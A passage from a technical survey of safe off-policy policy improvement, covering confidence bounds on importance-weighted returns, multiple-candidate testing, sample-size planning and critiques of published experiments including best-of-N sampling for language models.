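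which is 4.07 + 0.25 − 0.63 = 3.68 for the original target policy. A log with more successes than usual raises both averages, and the subtraction removes part of that shared luck. With one decision and rewards of 0 or 1, the covariance is $V(\pi)(1-V_0)$ and the variance of $R$ is $V_0(1-V_0)$. Pairing therefore wins whenever the target policy is worth more than half as much as the current one.

The advantage is largest for small changes. When the target policy picks B only 20% of the time, the contributions shrink to −0.11 and 1, a seventh of their earlier values, and the gap between the policies shrinks by the same factor. The paired test therefore has the same result for every policy that raises B's share, as it should, because the only open question in this example is whether B is better than A.

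Subtracting a constant $c$ from the returns further reduces the number of episodes required, from 510 to about 185 with $c=0.5$. The weights average 1, so $(w-1)(R-c)$ has the same mean as $(w-1)R$ for any $c$ fixed in advance. This is the doubly robust (DR) estimate with $c$ as the prediction in every case.

Exact bounds also work on the difference. If returns lie between 0 and 1, $(w-1)R$ can't fall below −1, however long the episode, so adding 1 gives the non-negative numbers that the capped and betting bounds require. With a well-chosen stake, the betting bound needs about 950 episodes in the small example, compared with 1,040 when the baseline was a known constant.

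### Other requirements

A team may also want to limit how much returns vary. The variance of the return under the target policy is $\mathbb E_b[wR^2]-V(\pi)^2$, so bounding it from above requires an upper bound on $\mathbb E_b[wR^2]$ and a lower bound on $V(\pi)$, each at δ/2. A direct upper bound on $\mathbb E_b[wR^2]$ is unreliable because the weighted squares have a long upper tail. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the team can instead compute a lower bound on the mean of $w(1-R^2)$ and subtract it from 1.

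The second requirement often concerns a different outcome. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) studied a technology company that wanted to send text messages to the users most likely to respond. User retention had to improve, and the cost of the messages could rise by no more than 50%.

The Seldonian framework of Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues covers all these cases. The designer looks for an algorithm $a$ that solves

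$$\max_a f(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big(g_i(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta_i\ \text{ for every } i .$$

Here $a(D)$ is the algorithm's output on the logs $D$, $f$ measures how good the algorithm is, and $g_i$ measures undesirable behaviour for the $i$-th requirement. Returning "No solution found" always counts as acceptable.

The team can add requirements without dividing δ among them. A policy that violates the cost limit can be accepted only if it passes the cost test, which happens with probability at most δ regardless of the other tests' results. Extra requirements do reduce power, since a good policy with an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests has only a 64% chance of passing both. Cho and colleagues divide δ by the number of outcomes, which makes all their bounds hold simultaneously but is stricter than the accept-or-reject decision requires.

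### Many candidates

When a team tests several candidate policies, a single wrong pass is enough to cause a failure. If it tests two policies on the same data and returns one that passes, the chance of accepting a worse policy can be as high as 2δ. With ten candidates, all slightly worse than the baseline, the chance is about 40% at δ = 5% if the tests are independent. A computer search may go through thousands of policies, and it tends to select those that look better on this log than they really are.

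The first standard solution is to hold back data for testing. Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the trajectories to search for one candidate and the other four-fifths to test it. In the small example, a paired test on 510 episodes then requires about 640 in total. The saving depends on the search finding a good candidate with only 130 episodes, 13 of which use B. The team also gets only one attempt, because testing another candidate on the same data after the first fails reintroduces the multiple-testing problem.

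The other solution is to test every candidate on all the data and divide δ among them. Testing ten candidates at 0.5% each takes about 2.5 times as many episodes as testing one at 5%. Testing a hundred takes 4 times as many, and a thousand takes 5.6 times as many. This slow growth makes the method attractive for a short list. But with an approximate bound, a smaller δ magnifies the effect of skewness. For the DR estimates in the small example, which have a long lower tail, a nominal error rate of 0.5% is really about 0.9% at the sample size the formula suggests.

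If the candidates have a natural order, say from cautious to bold, the team can fix that order in advance, test each policy in turn at the full δ, stop at the first failure and return the last policy that passed. This procedure can return a bad policy only if the first bad policy in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. However, if one policy fails, the team never tests the later ones, even if they are good.

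### Searching for a candidate that will pass

The safety test protects the team however it found the candidate, so any learning algorithm can do the searching. Thomas and colleagues get more power by designing the search around the test. For each policy they use the search data to predict the lower bound that the $m$ test trajectories would give. For the t-test, this prediction is

$$\hat L(\pi)=\bar X-t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

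with $\bar X$ and $s$ from the search data but $m$ from the test set. The search then maximises

$$\begin{cases}\text{the estimated value of }\pi & \text{if }\hat L(\pi)\ge V_0,\\ \hat L(\pi) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

It therefore looks first for a policy that should pass, and then for the best policy among those.

A policy that is predicted to pass may still fail. In the small example, with 200 search episodes and 800 test episodes, the lower bound on the paired difference predicted from a typical log is 0.03, well above zero, but the policy has only about a two in three chance of passing. The search makes this problem worse because it picks the policy with the most favorable prediction.

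To limit this overfitting, Thomas and colleagues restrict the search to mixtures that follow the new policy with probability α and the initial policy otherwise. If the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time, a mixture with α = 0.5 keeps that probability between 20% and 70%. They choose α by cross-validation. They run the search on part of the search data, compute its objective on the rest, and repeat this with up to 20 divisions of the data. On Mountain Car, this reduced the data that the exact-bound version needed from 900 trajectories to 400. When they have plenty of data, they drop the cross-validation because it takes a lot of computing time and overfitting is no longer a serious problem.

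This search-and-test procedure is a Seldonian algorithm with the single constraint $g(\pi)=V_0-V(\pi)$, or a quasi-Seldonian one if the bound is approximate.

### Daedalus: repeating the search

Once a new policy is running it produces new logs, which the team can use to look for further improvements. Daedalus, the repeated version of the algorithm, keeps a list of accepted policies that initially contains only the current one. Each round goes as follows:

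1. Run the policy on the list with the highest estimated value and collect a fixed number of trajectories.
2. Add a fifth of them to the search data and the rest to the test data.
3. Search for a candidate and test it.
4. If it passes and looks better than everything on the list, add it to the list and empty the test set.

The failure rate of δ applies to each round. Over $k$ rounds, the probability of accepting at least one policy below the baseline can be as high as $k\delta$. (The paper prints 2δ here, but adding up the rounds gives $k\delta$.) With δ at 5%, this bound reaches 100% by round 20, so it no longer guarantees anything about the whole run. A team that wants δ to cover the whole run could allow δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second, and so on. The fifth round's allowance is then 0.16%, and a test at that level needs about 3.2 times as many episodes as one at 5%.

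The baseline stays at the initial policy's estimated value unless the user raises it. A later policy can therefore be worse than the one it replaces without counting as a failure.

Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant, Daedalus2, that never empties the test set and also uses the test data to estimate which policies are best. This gives later tests far more data, but it breaks the strict guarantee. The old test data helped determine which policy was run, and that policy produced the search data used to choose the next candidate. When the same test data are then used to test that candidate, its weighted returns may be biased. With an exact bound, Daedalus2 is strictly safe only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues expect the error from reuse to be much smaller than the slack in their exact bound. That is plausible for the loose bound they used, but the tighter betting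 bounds leave less slack to offset the error.

### Picking the worse policy more often than not

Ranking candidates by their importance sampling (IS) estimates can favor a worse policy, even though each estimate is unbiased. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill) calls a selection method fair if, whenever it returns a policy, it is at least as likely to return the best candidate as any other. Selecting by IS estimates is often unfair in this sense.

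One of their examples is a chain of ten positions. Moving right earns nothing until the last position, where it earns 10 each time. Moving left earns 1 and returns the agent to the start. The behaviour policy moves left or right at random for 200 steps. One target policy goes right 99% of the time, which is nearly optimal, and the other goes left 99% of the time. The two target policies are equally far from the behaviour policy, so their importance weights have the same distribution. With 1,000 trajectories, IS ranks the worse policy higher about 60% of the time, and weighted importance sampling (WIS) does so about 95% of the time. The better policy earns its high rewards in trajectories that the random policy seldom produces, so a typical log contains little evidence in its favour.

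This affects the search described above, because Thomas and colleagues use WIS to estimate which of the policies likely to pass the safety test is best. An unfair ranking can waste the test on a poor candidate, but it doesn't invalidate the test, which uses separate data.

Episodes of different lengths cause a more systematic error. In another example, half the episodes last 2 steps and half last 80, whichever policy is running. One action pays off only in the short episodes and the other only in the long ones. The policy that favours the second action is worth almost 40, but its median IS estimate is 0.01. The other policy is worth about 1.4, and its median estimate is 0.98. Most of the long episodes get a tiny weight, so the estimate reflects only the short ones. Doroudi and colleagues point out that in a teaching program or a dialogue system, a bad policy may make people leave early, and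 the method would then favour that policy.

Their practical remedy is to compute a separate WIS estimate for each episode length and weight each estimate by how common that length is. This fixed the example. If the policy affects episode length, the frequency of each length under that policy is unknown. Their approximation for that case improved the results but still chose the worse policy more than half the time in one setting.

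They also give a selection rule with a guarantee. It returns a policy only if its IS estimate exceeds the other's by a margin based on Hoeffding's inequality, and otherwise it returns neither. The margin uses the sum of the largest possible weighted returns under the two policies. In the small example, this rule needs about 12,800 episodes to separate the target policies that pick B 80% and 20% of the time. Because both estimates come from the same log, the team can again pair them and use the range of the difference between the weighted returns within an episode, which reduces the requirement to about 5,700.

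### Choosing and testing on the same data

Holding back a test set wastes data when improvements are small and there are many candidates, as is often the case in online experiments. Cho and colleagues designed SNPL ("safe noisy policy learning") for that situation. It computes a lower bound for every candidate, adds random noise to the bounds and to the passing threshold, and shortlists candidates that clear the threshold. It then tests the shortlisted candidates on the same data.

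The noise makes this legitimate. Because of it, changing any one observation barely changes the probability of any particular short list, so the list can't be fitted closely to the luck of this log. The team pays by testing at a somewhat stricter rate,

$$\delta'=(\delta-s)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{2}-\gamma\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/s)}{2}}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much the list may depend on the data and $s$ is any number between 0 and δ. With $\gamma=0.1$, as in their experiments, an allowed rate of 10% becomes about 8%, which the method then divides among the short list instead of all the candidates.

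The company's randomised trial had about 1.2 million observations. Most were used to construct 2,949 candidate policies, which left about 13,000 for choosing and testing. Cho and colleagues drew repeated samples from these 13,000 and treated the estimates from the full set as the truth. With exact bounds and 12,000 observations, SNPL found an acceptable policy in 99% of 300 runs. The best of the alternatives, which either split the data or divided δ over all candidates, did so in 34%. SNPL never returned an unacceptable policy. With approximate bounds and at most 500 observations, up to 44% of the policies that one version of data splitting accepted were unacceptable.

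The ranking reversed in a simulation with stronger effects. With 500 candidates, SNPL found an acceptable policy in 19% of runs, while dividing δ among all the candidates found one in 63%.

The amount of noise may explain both results. For a half-and-half trial with these settings and a short list of ten, the paper's formulas give the noise on the threshold a scale of at least $1{,}600/\sqrt n$. At 12,000 observations that is about 15, while the outcomes lie between 0 and 1. The short list must then be close to a random draw, and the gain comes mostly from testing ten policies instead of 2,949. Testing so few works when a large share of the candidates are acceptable and fails when few are. When many are acceptable, a team could get much the same benefit by drawing ten candidates at random before looking at the data and dividing δ by ten.

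Another way to lower the cost of many candidates is to use the correlation between them. Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, select the policy that maximises

$$\hat V(\pi)-q\,\hat s(\pi),$$

where $\hat s(\pi)$ is the standard error and $q$ is the 1 − δ quantile of the largest standardised error among all the candidates. All the lower bounds then hold at once with probability 1 − δ, so the bound for the selected policy holds as well, with no further correction. With ten independent candidates and δ = 5%, $q$ is 2.57, barely less than dividing δ by ten would give. For ten policies that differ only in how far they raise B's share, the paired differences are perfectly correlated and $q$ stays at 1.645, as if there were one candidate.

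The guarantee applies to the bound that the method reports. To compare candidates with the current policy, the team applies the method to each candidate's difference in value from that policy and deploys the selected candidate only if its bound is at least zero. Chernozhukov and colleagues use the rule to divide a budget among US social programmes, based on estimates from randomised trials. Choosing the highest estimate would put all the money into one programme whose benefit is uncertain, whereas their rule accepts a lower estimated benefit in return for a more precise estimate. The method treats the estimates as jointly normal, so its guarantee is approximate in practice.

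### Changing only some decisions

A candidate can replace the current policy for only some people. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the learned policy may abstain for some people, who then get the treatment the current policy would give them. The method finds the policy with the highest estimated value, collects others that do nearly as well, and allows abstention wherever one of them chooses a different treatment from the best policy. It scores abstention as the average reward of the two treatments plus a bonus, which controls how cautious the learned policy is.

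The safe version runs this learner with several bonuses (five in the experiments), tests the resulting policies in turn on held-out data, and returns the first whose lower bound on the improvement is positive. Because it tries the next policy after a failure, it has to divide δ by five, which doubles the data each test needs. The candidates range from bold to cautious, so a team could instead test the most cautious one first and apply the stop-at-first-failure rule at the full δ.

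In simulations at δ = 5%, with 100 repetitions per setting, the method's error rate stayed at or below 5%. With 1,000 or more observations, it found improvements more often than both versions of the 2015 search-and-test algorithm that Sawarni and colleagues tried. With 500 or fewer, it did worse than taking the policy with the highest estimate and testing it once. Its bounds use the normal approximation, so these error rates are evidence only about the simulated problems.

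### How many answers a language model should generate

*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ideas to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and a separate scoring model picks one. A larger N raises the score, but because the scoring model is imperfect, the chosen answers can get worse beyond some point. The current policy is N = 1, and the candidates are larger values of N.

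The logs contain one answer per prompt and its true reward. Importance weights normally require the probability of each answer, which many commercial models don't reveal. Here the weight depends only on the answer's rank. If a fraction $F$ of the model's answers to the same prompt would score lower, and ties are negligible, the weight is

$$N F^{N-1},$$

and the team can estimate it by generating extra answers and scoring them. The mean squared weight is $N^2/(2N-1)$, or about $N/2$. With 3,973 prompts and N = 256, this gives an effective sample size of about 31, and Schweisthal and colleagues measured about 25.

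For each N, their no-harm rule computes the paired difference between the DR estimates for that N and for N = 1, with lower bounds that hold for all N at once. It picks the N with the highest lower bound if that bound is positive, and otherwise stays at N = 1. In the limit of large samples, the chosen N is guaranteed to do at least as well as N = 1 with probability at least 1 − δ.

Experiments with the rule used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 100 repetitions for each combination of language model and scoring model. In the hardest combination, every larger N reduced accuracy, so any change was harmful. Choosing the N with the highest DR estimate did harm in 73% of repetitions. The no-harm rule reduced this to 14%, still far above the usual 5%. With plain importance weighting instead of DR, the rate was 1%.

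The likely reason is the tail that makes DR risky with approximate bounds. Most answers were correct, so the estimate depended on rare wrong answers with large weights, each contributing a large negative correction. At N = 256, DR's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time in this combination. When Schweisthal and colleagues allowed N up to 512, where the effective sample size is about 10, the harm rate rose from 14% to 33%.

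Where larger N actually helped, caution sacrificed little accuracy. With the smallest language model and the better scoring model, the rule improved accuracy by 20.6 percentage points using DR, compared with 22.9 for choosing the highest estimate. With plain importance weighting, it gained 16.2 points instead of 21.9.

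## How many trajectories are needed and how often bad policies pass

If the log is just large enough for the margin of error to equal the gap between the two policies, a better policy has only an even chance of passing. To decide how large a log to collect, the team needs a formula for how that chance grows with the number of episodes. The same formula gives the chance that a worse policy passes.

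### The planning formula

Let $G=V(\pi)-V_0$ be the gap between the target policy's value and the baseline, and σ the standard deviation of the estimate from one trajectory. With the t bound and a few hundred trajectories or more, the policy passes if $\bar X$ is at least $V_0+z_{1-\delta}\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $z_p$ is the normal quantile (1.645 for δ = 5%). Since $\bar X$ varies around $V(\pi)$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$,

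$$\Pr(\text{pass})\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{G\sqrt n}{\sigma}-z_{1-\delta}\right).$$

Setting this equal to the desired power $P$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\delta}+z_P)^2}{G^2}.$$

The number of trajectories needed is proportional to the variance and inversely proportional to the square of the gap. In the small example, ordinary importance sampling (IS) has a variance of 4.07 and the gap is 0.14. The policy needs 562 episodes for a 50% chance of passing, about 1,280 for an 80% chance, and about 1,780 for a 90% chance. Directly counting the possible outcomes gives an 82% chance at 1,280 episodes, so the normal approximation is good enough here. If the team sets aside a fifth of its data to search for the policy, it needs 1,600 episodes in total for an 80% chance of passing.

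If B succeeded 60% of the time instead of 70%, the gap would be 0.07 and 80% power would require about 4,450 episodes instead of 1,280. The increase is a little less than fourfold because the variance also falls slightly. Lowering δ from 5% to 1% raises the requirement much less, from 1,280 to about 2,080.

The team has to choose σ and $G$ before it has the log. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the mean squared weight is an upper bound on the variance of IS, and the team can calculate it from the two policies. Here it is 6.44, which gives a conservative sample size of about 2,030 episodes. For $G$, the team should use the smallest improvement that would justify a switch, rather than the improvement estimated during the search, which is usually too optimistic.

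Exact bounds need more data, but raising the power increases the amount needed by a smaller proportion. If a bound's margin is $k/\sqrt n$ for a constant $k$, the required number of trajectories is $(k+z_P\,\sigma)^2/G^2$, so the $z_P\,\sigma$ term matters less when $k$ is larger.

| Bound and estimator | Episodes for an even chance | Episodes for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| t, doubly robust (DR) with a perfect model | 187 | 430 |
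| t, IS | 562 | 1,280 |
| Betting, IS, well-chosen stake | 1,040 | 2,100 |
| Empirical Bernstein, IS | 2,410 | 3,450 |
| Hoeffding, IS | 4,890 | 6,730 |

The betting figure for 80% assumes that the team checks the result only once. If the team checks after every episode, as the betting bound allows, it needs roughly 1,600 episodes.

With ten decisions per episode, the gap is 1.4 and per-decision importance sampling (PDIS) has a standard deviation of about 11,000, so the formula gives a required sample size of about 380 million episodes.

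### How often a worse policy passes

When the new policy is worse, $G$ is negative and the formula gives the chance that the policy wrongly passes. The table shows results for different true success rates of B in the small example, using 1,280 episodes, IS and the t bound. The baseline is the current policy's true value, which changes slightly with B's success rate.

| B's success rate | Target policy's value minus baseline | Chance of passing |
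|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.07 | 0.06% |
| 45% | −0.035 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 0 | 5% |
| 55% | 0.035 | 17% |
| 60% | 0.07 | 38% |
| 70% | 0.14 | 80% |

With a correct bound, bad policies can pass at close to the allowed 5% rate only if they are barely worse than the baseline. An experiment whose bad policies are all much worse than the baseline will therefore show almost no failures, even if its bound is somewhat wrong.

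Hoeffding's inequality gives such a loose bound that a policy worth exactly the baseline would pass less than once in a million logs of this size. This agrees with the simulations in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning* (2024), which tested three lower bounds at δ = 5%. The Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds never exceeded the true value in any setting, while the t bound did so about 5% of the time.

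### What a typical log certifies

When a log's sample average and variance equal the true values, the certified failure rate for the t bound is approximately $1-\Phi(G\sqrt n/\sigma)$. The table lists this rate for such logs in the small example.

| Episodes | t, IS | t, DR | Betting, IS | Empirical Bernstein, IS | Hoeffding, IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14% | 3% | 49% | 100% | 86% |
| 500 | 6% | 0.4% | 24% | 93% | 74% |
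| 1,000 | 1.4% | under 0.01% | 5.6% | 43% | 54% |
| 2,500 | 0.03% | under 0.01% | 0.08% | 4.4% | 22% |
| 5,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 4.7% |

With 250 episodes, only DR with the t bound would pass the policy at δ = 5%. The same 1,000 episodes give a certified failure rate of 1.4% or 54%, depending only on the bound, so a certified rate means little unless the team also states which bound it used.

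The very small figures for the t bound are not very reliable because the DR estimates have a long lower tail. At 1,000 episodes, the usual correction for skewness would nearly triple the certified rate of 0.007%. That correction is also unreliable because it is larger than the original figure.

The certified rate also varies widely from log to log. With IS, the t bound and 1,000 episodes, it is above 17% for about a tenth of logs and below 0.05% for another tenth. A high rate may therefore be due to chance.

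### Two million advertising trajectories

The advertising experiment of Thomas and colleagues shows how much data a small gap requires. At each of 20 steps, a policy received 31 numerical features describing a user and chose between two classes of advertisement. A click earned a reward of 1, but most trajectories contained no clicks.

The new policy raised the average from 0.0765 clicks per trajectory to about 0.086. Certifying an improvement at 95% confidence with the capped bound required 2 million logged trajectories. Hoeffding's inequality never gave a bound above −22 in the plotted range, which extends to 20 million trajectories.

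For comparison, an ordinary randomised trial of the two policies would need about 11,000 trajectories per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This estimate comes from the planning formula, with the variance of the return set equal to its mean. The two should be close because clicks are rare, provided they are also roughly independent. Using old logs avoids exposing anyone to an untested policy, but here it takes about a hundred times as much data.

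Reweighting is the main reason so many trajectories are needed. Going from 2 to 5 million trajectories raised the bound from 0.077 to 0.0803, which shrank its distance from the true value from 0.009 to 0.0057. That is a factor of 1.58, the square root of the 2.5-fold increase in data, as the planning formula predicts when variance accounts for most of the margin. In that case, replacing the exact bound with the t bound would reduce the number of trajectories needed by a factor of only about 2.7.

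Thomas and colleagues then ran the new policy for another million trajectories and computed a bound from all 6 million, printed as 0.81, presumably a misprint for 0.081. The new data had no reweighting noise, so the same kind of bound on the last million alone would have been about 0.085. Pooling the new data with the older, noisier data made the bound worse. A team in this position should decide beforehand to test the new data separately.

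### Certifying policies found by a search

Thomas and colleagues tested the complete search-and-test procedure for policy improvement on a 4 × 4 grid, Mountain Car and an advertising simulator built from another company's data.

The Mountain Car experiment used 100 trials at each of several log sizes. The exact bound needed 900 trajectories, the t bound needed fewer, and the BCa bootstrap needed the fewest.

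The repeated version of the algorithm, which collects new data with each accepted policy, found improvements with as few as 50 trajectories when it used BCa. The safety test used only 40 of these, which is very few for an approximate bound on importance-weighted returns. With 200 Mountain Car trajectories and an approximate bound, the one-off procedure reached an average return of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the repeated version reached 0.7 to 0.86. Better policies produce logs that contain more of the next candidate's behaviour, which makes the next test more powerful.

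The observed failure rate of under 0.6% on Mountain Car must be a share of individual tests or policies rather than of the 100 trials, since a single failed trial would already be 1%. The paper does not say how many tests or policies there were. Tests within one trial share data, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials would.

### IS against DR with good and bad candidates

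Jiang and Li compared IS with DR as the basis for a safety decision on Mountain Car, with up to 5,000 trajectories from a policy that chose actions at random. (Their IS was the per-decision version.) They split the data in four ways, fitted a policy to the training part of each split, and mixed it with the random policy in ten proportions. This gave 40 candidates. They scored each one on the remaining data as

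$$\text{estimate}-C\times\text{standard error}$$

and selected the candidate with the highest score. If no score exceeded the random policy's value, they kept the random policy.

DR led to much larger improvements than IS, which could rarely accept a policy that differed greatly from the random one. But almost all the candidates were good, so a method with little protection against bad policies could also do well, and both estimators achieved their best results at $C=0$, with no margin of error.

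Jiang and Li therefore ran a second experiment in which they trained the candidates to do as badly as possible. Both methods became less safe as $C$ fell. With 5,000 trajectories and the same $C$, DR was at least as safe as IS. This experiment tests safety better than most in this literature, because accepting any trained policy was a mistake. The mixtures also included policies only slightly worse than the baseline, which are the hardest to reject.

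The results are curves of the selected policy's average value, which can look acceptable even when a few runs go badly wrong, so they don't show how often a bad policy passed. Setting $C=1.645$ would not have guaranteed a 5% failure rate, because the procedure chose the best of 40 scores without correcting for the number of candidates. The experiment does support using DR instead of IS on a problem with deterministic dynamics.

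### Three cooperative games

Zorzi and colleagues do report how often their method accepted a policy and how often it accepted a bad one. They tested PDIS and DR, each with the capped Bernstein bound and the t bound, in three games. In Chain World, three agents move along a chain of ten positions only if they all choose the same action. In a modified Blackjack, two players draw cards only if they agree. In Level-Based Foraging, agents must combine their strength to collect food.

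Zorzi and colleagues counted a policy as acceptable if a chosen measure reached a threshold they set by hand. The measure was agreement between the agents in the first two games and the return in the third. Each game had four candidates, and in Blackjack only one was acceptable. The method tested each candidate at a quarter of the allowed failure rate.

| | Chain World | Blackjack | Level-Based Foraging |
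|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 200 | up to 10 | 25 |
| Episodes in the log | 20 to 2,000 | 10 to 10,000 | 10 to 10,000 |
| Runs at each log size | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| Allowed failure rate | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Acceptance with DR | about 25% at 20 episodes with t | begins at about 5,000 episodes | about 75% at 10,000 episodes with t |
| Bad policies accepted, DR with t | none | a few, in very small logs | none |
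| Bad policies accepted, DR with Bernstein | none | none | none |

The Bernstein bound generally accepted policies less often than the t bound, although the two were close in Level-Based Foraging at 10,000 episodes. The Blackjack failures fit the usual weakness of approximate bounds in small samples. They are more worrying than their low frequency suggests because the method accepted almost no policies at those log sizes, so one that did pass may well have been bad.

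PDIS had a perfect safety record because it accepted a policy in only one combination of bound and behaviour policy across all three games (Chain World with the t bound). The record shows that PDIS had too little power in these games, but it gives almost no evidence about whether its bounds were right.

The comparison method skipped the safety test and chose the policy with the highest estimated return. In Chain World it picked a bad policy in 10% to 25% of runs. In Level-Based Foraging it stopped failing at 5,000 episodes, because the requirement applied to the same return that it maximised. The safety test began to accept policies consistently only at about the same log size, when the comparison method no longer failed.

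Acceptance also depended heavily on how randomly the behaviour policy acted. In Blackjack and Level-Based Foraging, behaviour policies with a random-action rate below 0.3 led to very few acceptances, sometimes none. With large logs, more random policies led to acceptance in up to 100% of runs. The averages in the table combine these cases, so 5,000 episodes is not a general requirement for a team planning its own log.

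### Simulated insulin dosing

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment* describes an experiment with one simulated adult, much like the original diabetes study by Thomas and colleagues.

Each episode is one day, in which the policy makes a single choice of two settings for the formula that calculates insulin doses. The behaviour policy picks both settings at random within a square range that a physician might propose. The new policy does the same within a smaller square inside the first, with a third of its area. The importance weights are therefore 3 inside the smaller square and 0 outside it, which makes this an unusually easy problem for importance sampling.

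The requirement was that low blood sugar not become worse than under the behaviour policy, with δ = 5%. The experiment used 100 trials at each of ten log sizes up to 2,500 days, and every returned policy was tested on 2,000 newly simulated days. The algorithm began returning policies at about 15 days of data and returned one in every trial at about 1,000 days. No returned policy violated the requirement. The same search without a safety test returned harmful policies with up to 100 days of data.

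The earliest acceptances are less reassuring than this record suggests. Half the data went to the safety test, so a 15-day log left seven or eight days for it, and only two or three of those would fall inside the new square. If blood sugar left the simulator's physical range, the rest of that day received the worst possible score, so a few days can score extremely badly, but a sample of two or three days is unlikely to include one. With logs well beyond 100 days, the search no longer returned harmful policies even without the test, so the clean record there is little evidence that the test works.

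### What a run of zero failures can show

To judge a clean record, we can treat each run as a success or a failure and compute a confidence bound on the failure rate. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) does this for policies that learn by imitation, using a lower bound on the success rate that underestimates it by as little as possible. When no run fails, the calculation is short. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of $m$ clean runs is $(1-f)^m$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

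$$f=1-0.05^{1/m}\approx\frac3m .$$

| Experiment with no failures | Runs at each setting | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Thomas and colleagues | 10 | 26% |
| Level-Based Foraging, Zorzi and colleagues | 30 | 10% |
| Chain World, Zorzi and colleagues | 60 | 5% |
| Blackjack with Bernstein, Zorzi and colleagues | 80 | 4% |
| Grid, Thomas and colleagues | 100 | 3% |
| Diabetes, Seldonian Toolkit | 100 | 3% |
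| Diabetes, Thomas and colleagues | 200 | 1.5% |

The advertising and foraging experiments are too small to confirm that the failure rate stays within 5%. The failure rate in Chain World is well within its looser limit of 15%. Blackjack meets its 5% limit on average over four behaviour policies, but each policy had only 20 runs, so the failure rate for any one of them could be as high as 14%.

These limits apply to the whole procedure, including the choice of candidate. Suppose 6 of 60 runs proposed a bad policy and the test rejected all six. The procedure's failure rate is then probably below 5%, but the test itself could still pass up to 39% of bad policies. If a different search proposed bad candidates more often, the failure rate could rise sharply. Experimenters should therefore report both how many runs tested a bad candidate and how many accepted one.

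An experiment with no violations also can't confirm that the proof behind an exact bound is correct. A bound as loose as Hoeffding's would show no violations in thousands of runs even if its formula contained a moderate error. Kuzborskij and colleagues saw no violations of the valid bounds in 100 repetitions with 10,000 samples each, but none of those bounds was close to the true value. An approximate method stayed closer to the true value but exceeded it too often when δ was small.

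### How many repetitions would verify a 5% rate

If no run fails, 59 runs are enough to show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. One failure raises the requirement to 93 runs, and two raise it to 124. The experimenter has to fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good invalidates the calculation.

The number of runs needed depends on how far the true rate is below 5%. If it is 2%, about 250 runs give an 80% chance of showing that it is no higher than 5%. If it is exactly 5%, as it may be for a well-calibrated approximate bound, no practical number of runs can reliably show this. The experimenter can instead test whether the rate is below 6%, which takes about 3,300 runs for the same 80% chance.

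By this standard, many calibration studies are small. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used 200 independent trials to check two-sided 95% intervals that are valid only in large samples. The intervals missed the true value too often with about 200 trajectories or fewer, but the error rate fell to roughly 5% with more. A measured rate of 5% over 200 trials has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a serious problem but too large to distinguish 5% from 7%.

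As in the simulation check for approximate bounds, these runs should use a candidate whose value exactly equals the baseline's. They should also skip the search, so that every run tests the bound. The experimenter should repeat them at several log sizes, including the smallest the team would accept in practice, because the failures in Blackjack occurred only in very small logs. Measuring power requires a separate set of runs with a better policy. If the power is 80%, a hundred runs give an estimate with a standard error of four percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a method that is safe only because it accepts no policies.

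## What to do when the data are too few

When no bound reaches the baseline, the current policy stays in place, even if the new one is better. The team can then propose a smaller change, collect more informative logs, assume more about the environment, or try the new policy on a few users. Trying different bounds until one passes would break the guarantee.

### A smaller change of policy

Mixing the new policy with the current one does not reduce the number of episodes needed when each episode has only one decision. If the mixture follows the new policy with probability α, its importance weight is $1+\alpha(w-1)$, where $w$ is the new policy's weight. The paired difference and its spread are both multiplied by α, so the small example still requires 510 episodes.

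Mixing helps a great deal when an episode has several decisions. With $L$ decisions per episode, the largest weight under the original target policy is $8^L$. If the team mixes the two policies evenly at every decision, B's probability is 45% and the largest weight is $4.5^L$. For ten decisions, that is 3.4 million instead of 1.1 billion. If the service instead tosses one coin per episode and runs the chosen policy throughout, the weight is again $1+\alpha(w-1)$ and the gain disappears.

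The table applies the planning formula to episodes of ten decisions, using per-decision importance sampling, paired differences and the t bound at δ = 5%.

| Target policy's probability of B | Extra successes per episode | Largest weight | Episodes for an even chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 1,024 | 1,350 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 59,000 | 3,700 |
| 45% | 0.7 | 3.4 million | 64,000 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 1.1 billion | 170 million |

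The figures in the last two rows are optimistic because the t bound is unreliable with such weights. At 64,000 episodes, the even mixture has an effective sample size of only about 12.

The cautious policy in the first row gives up most of the improvement, but the team can take further steps. Once it has deployed the 20% policy, the new logs contain twice as many uses of B, so the second step can be somewhat larger. Going from 10% to 20%, 33%, 49%, 66% and 80% keeps the mean squared weight per decision at about 1.11 or below, and no step needs more than about 1,350 episodes for an even chance. Moving in steps takes time and divides δ, so a team that wants 5% overall has to test each of the five steps at 1%.

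### Logs that contain more of the new policy

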